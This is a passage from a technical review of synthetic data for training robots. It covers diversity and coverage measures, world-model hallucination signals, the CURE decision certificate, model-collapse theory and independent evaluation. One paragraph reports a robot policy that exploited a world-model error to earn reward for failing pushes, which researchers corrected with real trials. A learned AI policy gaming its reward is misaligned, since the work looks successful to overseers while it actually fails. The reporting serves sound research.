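V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

V ranges from 1, when all the recordings are identical, to n, when they are all unrelated. For two recordings with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, so the pair counts as about 1.2 recordings.

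*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) calculates the similarities from whole trajectories, including images, positions and actions. Its underlying measure ignores how fast a robot moves along a path, so a fast and a slow pour could look alike unless the recorded actions reveal the speed.

In the study, a dataset's entropy correlated with the success of policies trained on it, with coefficients from 0.74 to 1.00. But the datasets differed in size, and larger datasets tend to have higher entropy and produce better policies, so comparing datasets of equal size is fairer. On one simulated task, training on recordings chosen for variety worked clearly better than training on a random selection. On another, the two were mostly indistinguishable, and on a third, the varied selection was sometimes slightly worse when there were few recordings. On three of four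 real-robot tasks, training on a chosen subset worked better than training on the full dataset.

### When variety helps and when it hurts

*DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger test because every generation method supplied 3,000 successful demonstrations per task. Its generator is a simulated controller that is rewarded for completing the task and, only when it succeeds, for finding different ways to do so. Without that condition, it learns to fail in many different ways. Across four tasks, policies trained on the generator's data succeeded on average 62% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real robot. The strongest alternatives reached 40% and 39%, respectively.

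The team calculated one Vendi score from demonstrations with a single starting scene, to measure how many ways the robot solved the same problem, and another from the whole dataset. The whole-dataset score correlated more closely with the policies' success. Increasing the reward for variety helped only up to a point, after which the generator became less reliable at the task.

*OneDemo* (2026) generated data from one demonstration and compared it with an existing dataset, DexMimicGen. The new data covered nearly the same range of object positions, but the robot's movements relative to the objects varied less, and policies trained on it succeeded more often. Because the study compared two finished datasets, they may differ in other ways. Still, the two studies together suggest that a builder should vary the situations first, and then the ways of handling each one. If half the demonstrations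 pass to the left of the pitcher and half to the right, a simple policy may average the two paths and hit it.

The best mix also depends on the intended use. In *SPARQ* (2025), filtering generated reasoning problems for quality helped more on familiar kinds of problem, while filtering them for variety helped more on unfamiliar ones. Filtering for both worked best overall.

### Distance to real data

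A dataset can be varied and still miss what happens in real kitchens. One way to check is to compare it with real recordings. Let φ be a model that turns a recording into an embedding. The distance from a real recording y to the nearest generated example x is

d(y) = minₓ ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

The builder chooses a maximum distance and counts the real recordings that have a generated example within that distance. If 150 of 200 real pours have one, coverage is 75%, and the other 50 are worth watching to see what they have in common.

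The direction of the comparison matters. Measuring the distance from each generated example to the nearest real one shows how realistic the generated data are, but not how varied they are, so 10,000 copies of one real pour would get a perfect score. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), a study of medical data, uses distances to assess both realism and variety. Its filter gives priority to generated images that are close to real ones. It also gives priority to real images that are far from other real images, because rare findings are the first to disappear from generated data.

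The distances are only as reliable as the embedding φ. If φ responds mainly to colours and shapes, it may place a pour that fills the glass close to one that misses it. The real recordings also have to include the rare cases, or the comparison can't show that the generated data lack them.

### Checking against a list of required situations

A written list can include situations that nobody has recorded. Coverage is the fraction of listed situations that have at least k valid examples. The builder sets this threshold because a single example gives very little support.

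The list should contain combinations. Suppose it has five containers, four water levels, five counter surfaces and four outcomes, which makes 400 combinations. Five videos can show every container, level, surface and outcome at least once, but they cover at most 5 of the 400 combinations. In *Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025), the four factors are an obstacle's distance, angle, speed and heading. The generated data covered almost 100% of the combinations of up to three factors, but only 62.21% of the combinations of all four. The builder should remove any impossible or irrelevant combinations before aiming for 100%.

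RoboGene uses such a list to steer generation. It counts how often each setting, object and skill has appeared, picks the least-used setting, and gives the language model rarely used objects and skills that suit that setting to choose from. The tasks covered 91.5% of the listed skills, compared with 50.0% when the team removed this step. These scores favour RoboGene because it draws from the same lists that define the measure, whereas Gemini often invented objects that weren't listed.

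Tests on real robots don't have this problem. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the same policy separately on demonstrations of each source's tasks, then fine-tuned it on five new two-armed tasks. When they changed the objects, backgrounds, lighting or instructions, or added distractors, the policy succeeded 40.2% of the time after pretraining on RoboGene's tasks, 19.0% after the human-designed tasks and 15.8% after GPT-4o's. Almost all the human-designed tasks were physically feasible, so greater variety probably explains much of RoboGene's advantage over them.

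Builders can also use coverage to guide people who record demonstrations. *EgoGuide* (2026) scores the current camera view and wrist position before each recording to show whether the recording would add something new.

### Thin coverage and false predictions

None of these measures shows where thin coverage will cause errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this with a 350-million-parameter world model. They built a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours) from 210 simulated tasks and left 10 of those tasks out of the main training.

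The model made several kinds of false prediction. When shown an unfamiliar maze, it could instead draw the walls of one from its training data. It could predict much the same future whatever the robot did. Its predictions could also drift into something impossible, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

The researchers tested three warning signals that need no labels:

- **Round-trip error.** The world model works with compressed frames. The test expands a predicted frame into a picture, compresses it again and measures how much it has changed.
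- **Unstable refinement.** The model forms each frame in several steps from random noise. The test measures how much its estimate of the finished frame still changes in the later steps.
- **Disagreement.** The model predicts the same moment several times from different noise, and the test measures how much the predictions differ.

They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. The table gives the chance that a signal ranks a faulty prediction above a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

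| Signal | Model ignores the action | Scene drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Unstable refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The number of frames was barely better than guessing, which is good evidence against judging coverage by size. Hansen and Wang conclude that false predictions are inherently a coverage problem, but their results don't fully establish this. Distance to neighbouring data, a more direct measure of coverage, was a weaker predictor than their signals, and the amount of motion alone detected drift nearly as well as the best signal. Some scenes may simply be harder to predict.

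The remedies are better evidence that coverage matters. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of the data, and the 20 with the fewest made up 0.7%. Drawing training examples equally often from each task made the predicted frames more accurate and the model more responsive to actions, without any new recordings. Equal sampling did not improve the predicted frames on the 10 tasks the model had never seen.

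The team collected 50 trajectories for each of those tasks, retrained the model, and then used it to choose actions. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new trajectories | Score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for high round-trip error | 0.325 |
| Expert controller | 0.362 |
| Person playing freely | 0.362 |
| All of the above | 0.390 |

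The model performed worse when given recordings with random actions or no actions than when given no new data. Recordings chosen using the warning signal worked nearly as well as those from experts and people, although each score is based on only three trials per task. The study used only simulation, so noisy cameras and partly hidden objects could make the signals less reliable.

### CURE: measuring support for a decision

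In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) ask whether the training data cover the decision a robot has to make. Their method, CURE, applies to a planner that generates a video for each possible action and tends to choose the action with the best predicted result. They measure the planner's mistakes by regret, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen one. They scale regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

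Support enters through a weight,

α(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is how often the planner takes action a in scene x, and π_b(a | x) is how often that action appears in the training data for such scenes. If the planner always chooses a steep tilt that makes up 1% of the actions in those data, the weight is 1/0.01 = 100. A large weight means the planner relies on an action that is rare in the data.

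The certificate compares the planner with always taking some fixed action b:

Cert_b = E[û_π − û_b] − ε‖α_b − α_π‖

The first part is the planner's predicted advantage over b, averaged over scenes. The second part subtracts a penalty for possible error, where ε is the model's estimated error on validation clips, and α_b and α_π are the weights for action b and for the planner. The model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action, where τ is a small tolerance. Passing means that, with high probability, no fixed action would beat the planner by more than τ.

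Suppose there is one kind of scene, and the planner always chooses a gentle tilt, with a predicted value of 0.8, over a steep tilt, with 0.5. The predicted advantage is then 0.3. Let ε be 0.05. Here, the distance between the weights is √(1/p₁ + 1/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two actions' shares of the data. If each makes up 25%, the penalty is 0.14 and the certificate is 0.16, so the planner passes. If the steep tilt makes up only 0.5%, the penalty is 0.71 and the certificate is −0.41. The gentle tilt may still be the right choice, but the data contain too few steep tilts to tell.

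If the certificate fails, another formula estimates how many clips are missing:

d(x, b) = max(0, n[1/(|B|M) − π_b(b | x)])

Here n is the number of training clips, |B| is the number of possible actions and M is the largest acceptable weight. With 10,000 clips of one kind of scene, 10 actions and M = 20, each action needs a share of 1/200, or 50 clips. A steep tilt with 10 clips is short by 40, an action with no clips is short by 50, and an action with 300 clips needs no more. If the builder can make only 45 new recordings, the formula assigns 20 to the steep tilt and 25 to the action with no clips.

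The full procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the certificate for the ordinary world model and for versions that give rare actions more weight in training.
2. If none passes because support is low, record the missing clips and retrain.
3. If several pass, keep the one with the largest margin.
4. If two actions are too close to call, generate more videos of each, provided that both have enough support.

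### What CURE's tests found

In Language-Table, one of the test settings, a robot pushes a block towards a target on a table. The team deliberately narrowed the training data so that most clips showed a default action and only 25%, 5% or 0.5% showed anything else.

In the simulated version, the certificate approved 22% of decisions. Those decisions had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The 22% with the best image quality, measured by how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Perhaps the model predicts frames of the familiar default action most accurately, even in scenes that need a different one.

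Part of the certificate's success came from distinguishing good training sets from bad ones. It approved 37% of decisions when the training data were broadest and 4% when they were narrowest. Among the decisions of a single trained model, the certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.40, compared with −0.67 overall. That is still useful, and image quality had almost no correlation with regret among those decisions.

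With the narrowest data, placing 300 new clips where support was missing reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The team also compared ways of choosing the clips:

| Where the 300 clips came from | Regret |
|---|---|
| Where support was missing | 0.30 |
| Evenly spread over actions | 0.31 |
| The action that the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The same source as the original data | 0.38 |
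| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Spreading the clips evenly did almost as well here because nearly every action lacked data. The formula helped more when the team had to divide clips between well-covered and poorly covered situations, where an even split needed 900 clips to match CURE's result with 600. Oddly, 300 clips from the original source helped a lot, though only one or two of them should have shown anything but the default action. Part of the improvement in every row may therefore come from something other than coverage, such as the extra training.

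Easier remedies worked only when enough clips showed other actions. Giving those clips more weight in training reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when they made up 5% of all clips, but made no difference in this task when they made up 0.5%. Considering 128 possible actions instead of 16 didn't help at 0.5% either.

Most of these results come from a model with 28 million parameters, and each decision is a single action from a fixed set. Kim and colleagues also tested CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video model with about 2 billion parameters. Its approved decisions had a regret of 0.016, and the rest had a regret of 0.245. For the real Language-Table videos, the actions the robot hadn't taken couldn't be tested, so another model had to estimate their results.

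CURE tests planning with a world model rather than training a policy on the model's videos, but a builder can use the missing-clip formula wherever the data record which action the robot took. The new clips have to come from a robot or a trusted simulator carrying out the actions, because videos from the same world model add no evidence about what those actions do. The formula counts missing clips only for actions on the builder's list, so if "steady the glass" isn't listed, the builder won't get a count for it.

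## Deciding how much real data to keep over repeated rounds of training

After filling the gaps in a dataset, a builder will usually train again and may then use the new model to generate the next batch of data. In each round, the builder can either replace the earlier data, training only on the newest output, or accumulate data by adding the new output to what was there before. Over enough rounds, retraining can lead to model collapse, in which rare cases disappear and quality falls. Researchers disagree about how to prevent collapse, largely because they define it differently.

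### Collapse in the simplest case

Suppose a generator only has to choose how full a glass should be. In real kitchens, the levels follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that has learned this exactly produces 100 levels. The builder fits the next model to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and variance that make those 100 levels most probable. For n levels x₁ to xₙ with average m, the fitted variance is

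v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The average m comes from the same levels, so it lies closer to them than the true average does, and v tends to come out slightly too small. Its expected value is

E[v_new] = (1 − 1/n) v_old

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. If the builder replaces the data every round, 37% of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. The average also drifts, because each round adds a small random error. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 8 percentage points from the true value.

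Most runs lose more variance than this. A few runs keep a large variance by chance and pull up the average, while the median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the 1% bias, but the median run still keeps only about 36%.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 levels a round, the expected variance falls by only 1% in 100 rounds. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that Gaussian fitting collapses almost surely unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the builder keeps the old data. For example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls by more than about 2% in total.

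Rare cases can disappear much sooner. Suppose one pour in 1,000 uses an opaque mug, and the generator makes 1,000 videos. The chance that no video shows the mug is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, and the next model learns only how often each container appears, it gives the opaque mug a probability of zero. Under replacement, the mug then can't return, because every later dataset comes from a model that never produces it.

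An opaque mug that remains in the data after the first round has a similar chance of being lost in the next. The cumulative chance of losing it reaches 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A neural network might still produce an opaque mug by blending things it has seen, but the data would no longer include examples of pouring into one. If each round adds to the earlier data instead of replacing it, any opaque mug in the original recordings stays in the training set.

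### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, and trained the next model on that. They defined collapse as a growing drift from the real data that begins in the tail of the distribution. Ott describes the models losing rare patterns in the early rounds while their average performance still looked stable. Later their output narrowed and, in extreme cases, stopped making sense. In runs that kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

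Sampling is one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists the other two as the limits of what a model can represent and imperfections in its training. If a video model always fills the glass too slowly, the error comes from these other sources, and a larger sample would not remove it.

Alemohammad and colleagues (2024) studied image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. Their mathematical result defines collapse as the loss of all variance. If each model trains only on samples from the one before, the spread σ follows

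E[σ_new] = λσ_old

with λ no greater than 1, and it almost surely falls to zero. A λ below 1 means that the generator favours typical outputs. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, say that researchers have observed the same loss of variety in a diffusion model and in StyleGAN-2, an older type of image generator.

Favouring typical outputs can do far more damage than training on a small sample. If each round keeps 90% of the spread (λ = 0.9), only 35% is left after ten rounds. A robot builder lowers λ by keeping only the cleanest-looking videos, or by setting the generator to produce only its most probable ones.

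### Why keeping the old data helps

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people who add generated data don't normally delete the real data. They analysed linear regression, in which each model supplies noisy labels for the next. Let E be the test error after the first fit. After t rounds of equal size, the error is

- tE if the builder replaces the data
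- at most E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) if the builder accumulates them

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first-round error under replacement and at most 1.64 times under accumulation.

When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the full fitting noise to the error. When data accumulates instead, the newest batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much squared error. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a similar result for the Gaussian. If the builder accumulates data but never adds new real data, the expected squared error of the average stays between one and two times its first-round value.

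Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded. But the error never falls below its starting value, so the extra rounds teach the model nothing new about the real distribution.

### Objections to accumulation

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard: whether error keeps falling as the dataset grows, as it would with real data. They found that error can stop falling even when only 1% of the training data is generated, and that larger models and datasets don't reliably solve the problem.

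For example, suppose 1% of the distance labels come from a generator that makes every distance 10 centimetres too long, and the rest are right on average. The average label is then 1 millimetre too long, however many labels the builder adds. This counts as collapse by their definition, although a millimetre would affect few robots. If half the labels came from the generator, the error would be 5 centimetres. The result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop falling and still stay bounded. A robot builder needs to know how large the remaining error is compared with what the task allows.

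In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulation works for maximum-likelihood models if the models are regular enough. They also prove that without such conditions, a model can drift quickly even though the original data are still in the pool. Turgeman and Tirer point out that, for a fixed sample size, the guarantee covers only a certain number of rounds.

When a pipeline screens for relevant measurements before training, labels from earlier models can also cause it to discard a measurement that real labels would have kept. Later training then can't use that measurement. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines this problem, called screening collapse, in prediction from thousands of measurements. In a gene-expression dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 measurements, the measurements selected by three screening methods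 drifted away from those selected using real labels.

Accumulating data prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant measurements above the irrelevant ones. A larger pool makes the ranking more precise but can't correct a reversed ranking. A robot builder could have the same problem with a judge retrained on its own verdicts. If the judge has learned to reject opaque mugs, the builder can accumulate videos indefinitely without getting many that show opaque mugs.

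### How much fresh real data is enough

In recent theoretical work, Turgeman and Tirer study a setting where new real data enters the pool in every round, and the builder can't tell real examples from generated ones and trains on all of them. They define collapse as failing to converge to the true distribution. By that definition, accumulating data without adding fresh real data counts as collapse, even though the error stays bounded.

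Let r_t be the share of real examples in the batch added at round t, and let w_t be that batch's share of the whole pool. Their product is the share of the pool that is new and real. The model converges to the truth if, and only if, the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite:

Σ r_t w_t = ∞

With batches of equal size, w_t is roughly 1/t. Any fixed share of real data then works, even 1%, because the sum of 0.01/t grows without limit. The real share may also fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) does, at 22% in round 100 and 11% in round 10,000. A share of 1/√t falls too fast, from 10% to 1% over the same rounds.

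No robot builder will run 10,000 rounds, so the speed of convergence matters more. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated average falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor, but it falls much more slowly if more than half is generated.

| Generated share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
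|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

The error can also rise before it falls. In a calculation that started with 20 real examples and added 10 examples per round, the error first rose by 25% when 90% of each batch was model-generated, and by 62% when 99% was. A builder who stopped after a few rounds would see only the rise.

The team also retrained a diffusion model on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Image quality stayed better than at the start with any fixed share of fresh photographs. Without fresh photographs, quality never improved, though it didn't worsen without limit. When a quarter of each batch was generated, quality improved at about the same pace as with real photographs alone. When the generated share was high, quality stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory doesn't predict.

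Unlike the builder in this theory, robot builders can use an origin record to identify which recordings are real. With a million examples, of which 90% to 95% were generated, estimating the average from the real ones alone would cut the squared error about a thousandfold. Generated data may still be worth keeping, because the theory assumes a generator that learns only from the pool, whereas the video model in DreamGen had also learned from internet video.

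Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, consider a builder who doesn't accumulate. Each round mixes a share a of fresh real data with output from the latest model. They measure collapse by how far the model's distribution diverges from the real one. When the errors in each round are small and shrink fast enough, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by

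(1 − a)²ᵐ

| Fresh real share | Left after one round | Left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | Almost nothing |

Fresh data thus reduce old errors but don't stop the model from making new ones. If every round adds at least a certain amount of error, the divergence never disappears. The analysis also assumes that each round has enough examples to train the model accurately, so 50% fresh data in a tiny dataset would not give the protection shown in the table.

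In a test on artificial data, the samples spread out over 20 rounds when 10% of the data was fresh, and stayed stable when 90% was. Collapse therefore doesn't always make data narrower, so a diversity score could rise while the data get worse.

### From new images to copies

A generator can also collapse while its overall variance barely changes. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) define collapse as a shift from producing new images to copying the training images. They trained a diffusion model on 32,768 CIFAR-10 photographs, then in each round trained a new model from scratch on the previous model's output. The early models produced new images, but after several rounds they could only copy.

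To measure this, the team averaged the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image. This average fell almost exponentially, while the variance of the generated images fell only slightly. The images had gathered into many small clusters that were still spread across the original range. In the pouring example, the videos would still show glasses from nearly empty to full, but they would contain only a few dozen distinct pours.

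Small datasets were affected first. With 1,024 photographs, the model copied in every round, starting with the first. Many robot tasks have far fewer than 1,024 real demonstrations, but each video contains many frames, and builders usually start from a pretrained model. The threshold for robots is therefore unknown.

Copying also increased when the team accumulated the data but trained on a random subset of fixed size. By the eighth round, only 12.5% of that subset was real. The test covered fewer than ten rounds, so it can't show whether the decline would have levelled off.

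The team got better results by building the subset one image at a time, each time adding the image farthest from all those already chosen. On a collection of face photographs, this raised the share of real images in the eighth-round subset from 12.5% to 65%, without labels showing which images were real. In one of the accumulation tests, it lowered the eighth-round FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 75.7 to 44.7. A video in which a robot's arm bends backwards is also far from all the others, so a robot builder should remove faulty videos before using this method.

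Another of their tests shows that adding real data doesn't guarantee an improvement. The first model, trained on 32,768 real photographs, had an FID of 28.0. The team then added 10,000 generated images and 10,000 new photographs to the pool and trained a second model on 40,000 images chosen at random. It had a worse FID of 30.8. A random sample of that size contains about 32,400 real photographs, slightly fewer than the first model had, and about 7,600 generated images. Choosing the 40,000 images for variety instead gave an FID of 27.5. Builders should therefore count how many real recordings reach each training run, because adding them to the pool may not increase that number.

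### Repeated rounds with real robots

Three robot studies alternate between real trials and a world model. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improves a pretrained policy on tasks such as scooping snacks and erasing marks. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a robot place a cup and push a cube. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds generated experience while the robot practises.

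| Study | Real data | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 25 demonstrations per task category, then 50 trials per category in each of two rounds | 39.2 points above the starting policy |
| Liu and colleagues | About 50 successes and 50 near-successes per task, then trials of the improved policy | Cup: 13.3%, 36.7%, 50.0%; cube: 26.7%, 40.0%, 53.3% |
| Xue and colleagues | 20 demonstrations per task, then continuous practice | 82%, compared with 56% without generated data |

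None of the three studies isolates collapse. Their world models learn from recorded trials and never from their own videos, which removes the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. None compares the effects of replacing and accumulating data, or varies the share of real data over many rounds. Two also stop after two rounds, which may be too few to reveal collapse. When Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues retrained language models with some new human-written text at every stage, they couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

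Ouroboros-Spatial ran for four rounds, but it doesn't test collapse either, because its answers came from 3D scans. In *DexTouch-WM*, scores fell when generated trajectories replaced half the real ones, but the study covered only one round, so it doesn't show what repeated rounds would do.

The robot studies show why fresh trials matter. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions from 20 failed real-robot interactions in their world model. When trained only on expert demonstrations, the model wrongly showed 11 of them succeeding. After it also trained on the policy's own trials, many of which failed, it got only one wrong. The team kept all the trials from earlier rounds and mixed in DROID, a large robot dataset, to keep the model from overfitting to the new trials.

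They then had the world model generate 500 trajectories per task and trained the policy on the successful ones, together with the successful real trials. This raised success by 11.6 points over using the real trials alone. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, success fell when they left out the real trials or halved the number of generated trajectories. The real trials therefore helped the policy directly as well as through the world model.

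In Liu and colleagues' first round, the policy learned to exploit an error in the world model. When pushing the cube, it moved the gripper in front of it, because the world model had not learned that this would fail. The team added real trials of this policy to the data and retrained the world model, which would otherwise have kept rewarding the mistake. They then trained a new policy from the original version, and it pushed more precisely.

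Each success rate in that study comes from 30 trials. The second round raised the number of successes from 11 to 15 on one task and from 12 to 16 on the other. Those increases could be due to chance, but the gain over both rounds is much clearer.

Xue and colleagues describe another way that errors can build up, even within a single round. Their policy learns from a second model, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic bases part of each estimate on its own estimate for the next step. If every generated step has an error ε in the same direction, the total error is roughly

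ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to the next step. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100 times the original error. The team therefore limits the weight of generated data and lowers it further while the policy is uncertain. They also balance generated successes against failures, so that the critic doesn't become too optimistic. Two other methods that used the same world model reached 64% and 69%, compared with 82% for this one, so how the policy uses generated data seems to matter. But the methods differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't single out the limit as the cause.

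A follow-up to *WoVR* gives another hint that world models can overestimate success. The researchers recorded 500 trials, trained a world model on them and generated 512 trajectories from matching starting positions. They kept only the successes, which were 401 of the real trajectories (80%) and 480 of the generated ones (94%). If the same policy produced both sets, the world model made success look more common than it was. The filtered trajectories helped less when the starting positions varied, and the researchers concluded that such data are useful but incomplete.

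### What the theory leaves out for robots

The theory assumes that fresh real examples come from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. A robot's own trials don't, because they reflect the situations the builder sets up and the actions the policy tends to produce. A round can therefore contain 50% fresh real data and still lose rare cases.

A policy can work well without reproducing everything in its training data. Discarding clumsy pours, for example, deliberately narrows the data and may help the robot pour better. A loss of variance would count as collapse as Alemohammad and colleagues define it, but it harms the robot only if the lost variety includes situations the robot will meet or ways of recovering from mistakes.

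A direct test would run at least six rounds with the same total amount of data in each arm. One arm would train the world model only on its latest videos, a second would train it on the original recordings and the generated videos from every round so far, and a third would also add new real trials. Comparing real robots' success on common and rare tasks after each round would show whether they suffer the collapse seen in image and language models, and how much real data is needed to prevent it.

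### A rule for each round

No robot experiment has established a safe percentage of real data. The numbers in this rule come from Gaussian theory and the studies above, so they are starting points.

1. Keep every real recording, including failures, in an archive that later rounds can't change. Mark each one as real so that it can be weighted separately.
2. Train the generator only on real data if there are enough, as Guo and colleagues did. Its errors may still reach the policy, but the next generator won't learn from them.
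3. If the generator has to learn from generated data, accumulate the data and make at least half of each training set real. If there are too few real recordings for this, use less generated data. Repeating a small archive many times may teach the model to copy it.
4. Add fresh real trials of the current policy every round. Fifty per task category worked for Guo and colleagues. Set aside some of them for rare situations and for actions that the policy seldom chooses, because ordinary trials will probably miss these.
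5. In each round, train one policy with the new generated data and one without them, using the same real data. Keep the generated data only if they help on the real robot.

Some changes are reasons to stop generating:

- Success on the real robot falls, or falls on rare cases while the average stays the same.
- The world model predicts success more often than the robot achieves it, and the gap is growing.
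- Generated examples are getting closer to their nearest training examples, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.
- A small model trained only on the latest generated data does worse on real test data than one trained on the previous round's. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, use a test of this kind, training a classifier on each round's generated images and testing it on real ones.

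A small change, such as a drop from 15 to 12 successes in 30 trials, may be chance, so the builder should run more trials before acting on it. If the decline is real, the builder should discard that round's generated data, return to the last generator that worked and record new trials where the policy fails. A builder who has kept the real recordings can train a new generator from them even after collapse. Xie and Hu say that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, which may be true when only the collapsed model and its output remain.

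## Testing the trained model independently of the generator

A builder can see whether generated data helped by training one policy with it and one without it. Finding out whether the data was worth its cost requires two more policies, and a fair test of all four has to be independent of the generator.

### Four policies to compare

Suppose a builder has 100 real pours and 5,000 generated ones. Generating, filtering and auditing the videos cost as much as ten hours of teleoperation. *RoboDream* reports 2.4 minutes per episode, so the same money would have paid for 250 more real pours. The builder trains one policy on the 100 real pours, one on the generated pours, one on both, and one on 350 real pours.

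| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Both against 100 real | Whether the generated pours add anything to the recordings already in hand |
| Generated only against 100 real | Whether generated pours can stand in for recordings |
| Both against generated only | Whether the real recordings still matter |
| Both against 350 real | Whether the money was better spent on the generator or on the robot |

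The last comparison matters most when deciding what to buy. The Grounded-Dreamer experiment came close to it by comparing a set of 5 real and 50 generated trajectories with a set of 50 real ones, but the result answers the buyer's question only if the two sets cost the same. The real-only policy should also be trained on any recordings that the builder used to adapt the video model. Otherwise, a gain may come from those recordings rather than the generated videos.

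All four policies should train for the same number of steps. The policy with 100 pours will then train on each one 51 times as often as the policy with 5,100 does, so it may start to memorise them. To allow for this, the builder can save copies of each policy during training and pick the best one using real recordings set aside for that purpose.

The effect of extra training can look like an effect of the data. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, fine-tuned a released robot model on data that included failed attempts, and its average success on simulated tasks fell from 98.65% to 96.55%. But a copy trained for equally long on the original data fell to 96.80%, so the added data account for only about 0.25 points of the 2.1-point drop.

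Training runs also differ by chance. When the team repeated the fine-tuning four times, the share of failed attempts that the model mistook for successes ranged from 30% to 43%. A builder who trains each policy only once can't tell whether a difference of that size is due to chance.

### How tests become circular

Tests can depend on the generator in several ways. A model related to the generator may write the questions or score the answers. The test scenes may come from the same collections as the training scenes, as they did for Ouroboros-Spatial. The builder may also test the policy inside a world model that shares the generator's mistakes. World Labs, for example, uses one simulation engine both to train policies and to predict which will succeed on hardware, so only the hardware trials are independent.

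Judge models related to the generator tend to favour its output, and even an unrelated one can rate a failure as a success. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes three generated videos in which the scene hardly changed. The judge model scored them 5, 5 and 4 out of 5, and it was generally more lenient than people. Measuring the water with a kitchen scale under the glass avoids this problem, provided the builder decides before the trials how much water counts as success.

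### Tests written by a model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. After several rounds of work on the prompts, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared human-written and generated items against the tests' guidelines. They preferred the generated items more often in five of six categories.

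The team removed invalid and ambiguous items and gave both versions to five models. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version, but the models' ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, the ranking changed. The table gives the percentage of question groups in which a model answered correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions.

| Model | Human-written CondaQA | Generated CondaQA |
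|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 |

The best model on the human-written version came last on the generated one. All three models that gained on the generated version come from OpenAI, which also made the generator, and this may have helped them. But judging by the percentages, each version had only 43 or 44 groups, few enough for chance to reorder the models. Sharing a developer with the generator also can't explain the DROP results, where Llama gained the most.

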